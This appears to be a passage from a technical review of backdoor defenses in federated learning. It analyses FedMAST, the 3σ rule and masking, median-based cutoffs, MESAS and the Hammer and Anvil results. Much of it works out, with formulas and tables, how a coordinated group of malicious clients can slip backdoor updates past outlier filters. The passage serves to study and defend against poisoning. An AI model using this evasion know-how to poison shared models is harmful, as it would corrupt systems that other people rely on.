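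They also tested FedMAST without a clean history, with one malicious client among the ten in each round from the beginning. FedMAST accepted both malicious updates in the two-round warm-up, and backdoor accuracy reached about 20%. It then rejected all 98 that followed. This is encouraging, but the test was mild because FedMAST's baseline uses medians, which one attacker in ten can hardly move. A larger group of attackers during the warm-up could do much more damage.

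FedMAST still has more than 20 preset values, including a limit of three scaled deviations from the median and an 85th-percentile cutoff for one of its scores. Subramanian and colleagues say they chose these values once, without optimizing them for any attack or dataset. The same implementation kept backdoor accuracy at 0.22% and 0.14% on two sets of handwritten characters, so detection seems to carry over well.

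The rejection rate for honest updates is less stable. On CIFAR-10, FedMAST rejected between 4.2% and 23.8% of them, depending on the attack. In a separate experiment with one attack and three degrees of non-IID data, the rate was between 24.4% and 29.4%, and the five worst-affected data partitions had 82% to 93% of their updates rejected. The researchers suggest calibrating the filter separately for each client. That could help the clients it rejects most often, but it needs enough honest rounds from every client, and the cutoff for a client that was malicious from the start would be based on its malicious updates.

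Leaving suspicious rounds out of the history protects the baseline but can also make it out of date. In the main experiments, FedMAST flagged 98% of the attacked rounds as suspicious during one attack and all of them during another. A rolling baseline would hardly have changed in either case, however much the honest updates changed.

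## Attacks that each kind of rule misses

Raising a cutoff rejects fewer honest clients, but it lets through every malicious client whose score falls between the old cutoff and the new one. Suppose honest scores follow a normal distribution, and malicious scores have the same spread but average two or four standard deviations higher.

| False-positive rate | Malicious accepted, 2 higher | Malicious accepted, 4 higher |
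|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 4.7% |
| 0.1% | 86% | 18% |

Hallaji and colleagues measured the same trade-off between rejecting honest updates and accepting malicious ones when they raised FedNIA's λ from 2 to 3. The trade-off disappears only if a gap separates the scores of honest and malicious updates, because any cutoff inside the gap then makes no errors. A better score can widen the gap and reduce both errors. The decision rule sets the cutoff, and attackers can influence some rules more than others.

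### Below a fixed threshold

A fixed bound on the length of each update limits how far attackers can shift the shared model in one round, but the server accepts every malicious update below the bound, and small shifts can add up over many rounds.

The protection the cap gives depends on the task. Sun and colleagues stopped a backdoor in a digit classifier with a cap of 3. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) capped the length of updates while training on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. A single attacker who stayed within the cap reached 90.5% backdoor accuracy, with main-task accuracy at 87.9%. They found that one attacker was enough at any cap that still let the model learn properly. Their attacker was unusually well informed, since it saw all the honest updates before sending its own.

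### How a group of attackers defeats the 3σ rule

Malicious scores help to determine a cutoff computed from the round. Suppose a fraction p of the scores sit together at a distance d above the rest, which are all at zero. Then

mean = p × d

standard deviation = d × √(p(1 − p))

The malicious scores are (1 − p) × d above the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation gives

distance from the mean = √((1 − p) / p) standard deviations

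The distance d cancels out, so making the group's scores a thousand times higher does not make the rule more likely to flag it. The group is more than 3 standard deviations from the mean only if p, the share of attackers, is below 10%. Nine attackers out of 20 are only 1.1 standard deviations from the mean. Any spread among the honest scores increases the standard deviation and makes that number smaller still.

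Statisticians call this masking. Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, came across it in data on disk drives grouped in sets of 14, where no standardised score ever exceeded 3.474. They derived the limit for k equal outliers among n values, using the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1:

√((n − 1)(n − k) / (nk))

When the 3σ rule computes the mean and sample standard deviation from all n clients in a round, a single outlier can lie at most (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. This limit is 2.85 for ten clients, 3.02 for 11 and 3.47 for 14. The rule therefore cannot reject any client in a round of ten or fewer, whatever they send.

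CustodianFL, the filter in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, rejects clients whose scores are more than λ standard deviations above the mean. The researchers call this the 3σ rule, but when they tested values of λ from 0.5 to 3 with four attackers among ten clients, 0.5 worked best. The limit on how far outliers can be from the mean explains this result. Four equal outliers among ten can be at most 1.16 standard deviations away, so a λ of 1.5 or more could not have removed all four.

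A λ of 0.5 would reject about 31% of honest clients in an attack-free round with normally distributed scores. To avoid this, CustodianFL applies the cutoff only if some client's model has a low cosine similarity to an earlier model. With a fixed similarity threshold of 0.5, this first check succeeded at least 93% of the time in the tests. But if an attack evades the check, the cutoff is never applied.

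*Defending against Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning via User Elimination* (Galanis, 2024) tested a similar rule on the training losses that clients report. The rule rejects any client whose loss is more than one standard deviation above or below the mean. This cutoff can catch a group of up to half the clients, but it would reject 32% of clients if all were honest and their losses were normally distributed.

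Grubbs' test, a standard test for a single outlier, adjusts its cutoff to the number of values. For ten clients, the cutoff is 2.29 at a significance level of 0.05, by the formula in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute. Adjusting the cutoff solves the problem of small rounds but not masking. Repeating the test after each removal does not help if the first pass finds nothing. In one NIST example, the repeated test stops immediately although the data contain three outliers. The generalized ESD test finds all three because it removes the most extreme values one at a time, up to a preset number, before deciding how many are outliers.

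### What the median resists

Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, illustrate masking with five measurements of a length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.28 and 63.1, the last with a misplaced decimal point. The wrong value is only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, the largest distance possible with five values. It is 1,277.5 scaled MADs from the median.

One bad value can move the mean and the standard deviation by any amount. Attackers need about half the values to do the same to the median or the MAD. A smaller group can still move them a limited distance, and the table shows how far this raises the cutoff. The table assumes a large round with normally distributed honest scores, malicious scores that are all far higher, and SURA's cutoff of 2.03.

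| Malicious share | Malicious group's distance from the mean, in standard deviations of all scores | Median rule's cutoff, in honest standard deviations above the honest average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 6.8 |
| 45% | 1.1 | 9.4 |

When 45% of clients are attackers, the median rule still catches those with extreme enough scores, but it accepts many that it would reject if there were fewer of them. In the earlier round with 11 honest clients and nine attackers scoring 1.26 to 1.34, its cutoff would be 1.316, so it would remove three attackers and accept six, although all nine score well above every honest client. If all nine scored 2.0 instead, the cutoff would stay the same and the server would remove them all.

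Replacing only the mean with the median is less effective. If the server still divides by the standard deviation, a distant group of malicious updates can score at most 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of clients that are malicious. This limit is 3.3 when 10% of clients are malicious and 2.0 when 45% are.

*Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning* (2024) also uses a median-based score and describes filtering as generally impossible once half the clients are malicious.

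The median also does not protect against malicious updates that look ordinary. In *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out that carefully made updates can get past most filters based on medians or distances. They instead score each update using the signs of its entries.

When a server takes the median of every parameter instead of the average, it overlooks updates from underrepresented clients, according to *Towards Attack-tolerant Federated Learning via Critical Parameter Analysis* (2023). A median-based filter can treat these clients as outliers even when they are honest.

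### When a test raises no alarm

A test's power is the probability that it raises an alarm when there is an attack. Power falls when the round has few clients, the deviation is slight or the significance level is strict. Suppose the average distances on the two sides of the median differ by one standard deviation of those distances. To detect this 80% of the time, a t-test needs about 50 clients at a significance level of 0.01 and about 100 at 0.0001. If the difference is half as large, it needs about 190 clients at 0.01 and about 370 at 0.0001.

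The number of attackers also matters, even when their scores are extreme. The table shows MESAS's tests applied to one score in a round of 20 clients, with the attackers' scores clustered very far above those of the honest clients.

| Attackers | Distance from the mean, in standard deviations | t-test, p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 0.0002 |
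| 8 | 1.2 | 0.00001 |
| 9 | 1.1 | below 0.000001 |

With seven attackers, three honest clients are still on the attackers' side of the median, so the distances on that side vary too much for the t-test to reach significance at the 0.0001 level. The 3σ rule catches a lone attacker, but two attackers at the same distant score would escape all four of MESAS's checks at that level. Levene's test may catch some groups of three to seven attackers, depending on whether the software measures deviations from the mean or the median.

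These figures follow from the procedure as Krauß and Dmitrienko describe it, but the researchers reported no unexpected results when they varied the share of attackers, so their software may differ from the description. In one passage, they split the scores at the mean instead of the median, which would leave a distant group alone on its side and make it easy to detect.

A statistical test can also miss attackers when the scores form two groups of equal size. Suppose ten honest clients score 0.95 to 1.04, while nine attackers and one unusual honest client score 1.25 to 1.34, all in steps of 0.01. The median is 1.145, and the scores above it lie at the same distances from it as the scores below. Every p-value is 1 and no score is extreme, so the server accepts all nine attackers even though most clients are honest.

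The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a round is honest. Suppose one round in ten contains an attack that shifts the difference in average distances by three standard errors. A t-test at a significance level of 0.0001 detects such an attack 19% of the time, so 8.3% of the rounds without an alarm would still contain an attack, only slightly less than the original 10%. At a level of 0.05, the share would fall to 1.7%, but the test would also raise a false alarm in 5% of honest rounds.

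### Hammer and Anvil

Fenaux and colleagues argue that a filter's blind spot for small deviations is unavoidable. They sort backdoor attacks by how far the average malicious update lies from the average honest one:

δ = ‖expected honest average − expected malicious average‖

The "anvil" consists of defenses against large δ, which either reject outliers or limit each update's influence. Any such defense that lets the model learn must accept some updates, so it will also accept malicious updates that are close enough to honest ones. The "hammer" removes a backdoor after the updates are combined by training the shared model further on clean data. This works when δ is small, but removing a strongly embedded backdoor takes so much retraining that the model's ordinary accuracy drops.

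If the anvil stops every attack with δ above δ₁ and the hammer removes every backdoor with δ below δ₂, an attack can succeed only if its δ lies between δ₂ and δ₁. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pairs of defenses have δ₂ at least as large as δ₁, which would leave no gap.

The tests used CIFAR-10 and 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious. The attackers knew the defense, its settings and every honest update in the round. For the hammer, the server retrained the model on 2,000 clean images, 4% of the training data, and limited the size of each training step. The table shows how many attackers it took to break each defense. Multi-Metrics keeps the 30% of clients whose models are closest to the others by three measures. Median of means puts clients in random groups, averages each group, and takes the medians of those averages.

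| Defense | Attackers needed, alone | Attackers needed, with retraining | Backdoor accuracy, with retraining | Main-task accuracy, with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on length | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

Krum and retraining each failed against a single attacker when used alone, and backdoor accuracy with retraining was 87.5%. Together they withstood eight attackers. Three combinations, including this one, also withstood eight attackers on non-IID data and on handwritten digits.

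Fenaux and colleagues count an attack as withstood if backdoor accuracy stays below 50%, which is a generous standard. With Multi-Metrics and retraining, the model still gave the attackers' answer on more than a third of trigger inputs. Main-task accuracy was also 5 to 10 percentage points below the 84.6% of an undefended model under attack by eight clients. The failures of the length bound and median of means show that combining the two types of defense is not enough by itself.

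The results support the conjecture but do not prove it, since a stronger attack might break the three surviving pairs. The theory also assumes that outlier rejection works better as δ grows, but this is not true of the 3σ rule. If at least a tenth of the clients are malicious and have similar scores, the rule misses them however far their scores are from the rest. The anvil therefore needs a rule whose threshold malicious scores can shift only by a limited amount.

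Fenaux and colleagues expect MESAS to fail the same way Multi-Metrics does, but they could not test it because its code is not public. Krauß and Dmitrienko tested MESAS against attackers who imitated several of its scores, but those attackers did not know the other clients' updates. Neither paper shows how MESAS would perform against attackers who know those updates.

The results mean that a filter with few errors in tests can still let a backdoor build up from updates that are reasonable to accept. Reducing that risk requires a second defense that acts on the combined model. The one tested here needs 20 times as many clean examples on the server as FLTrust used.
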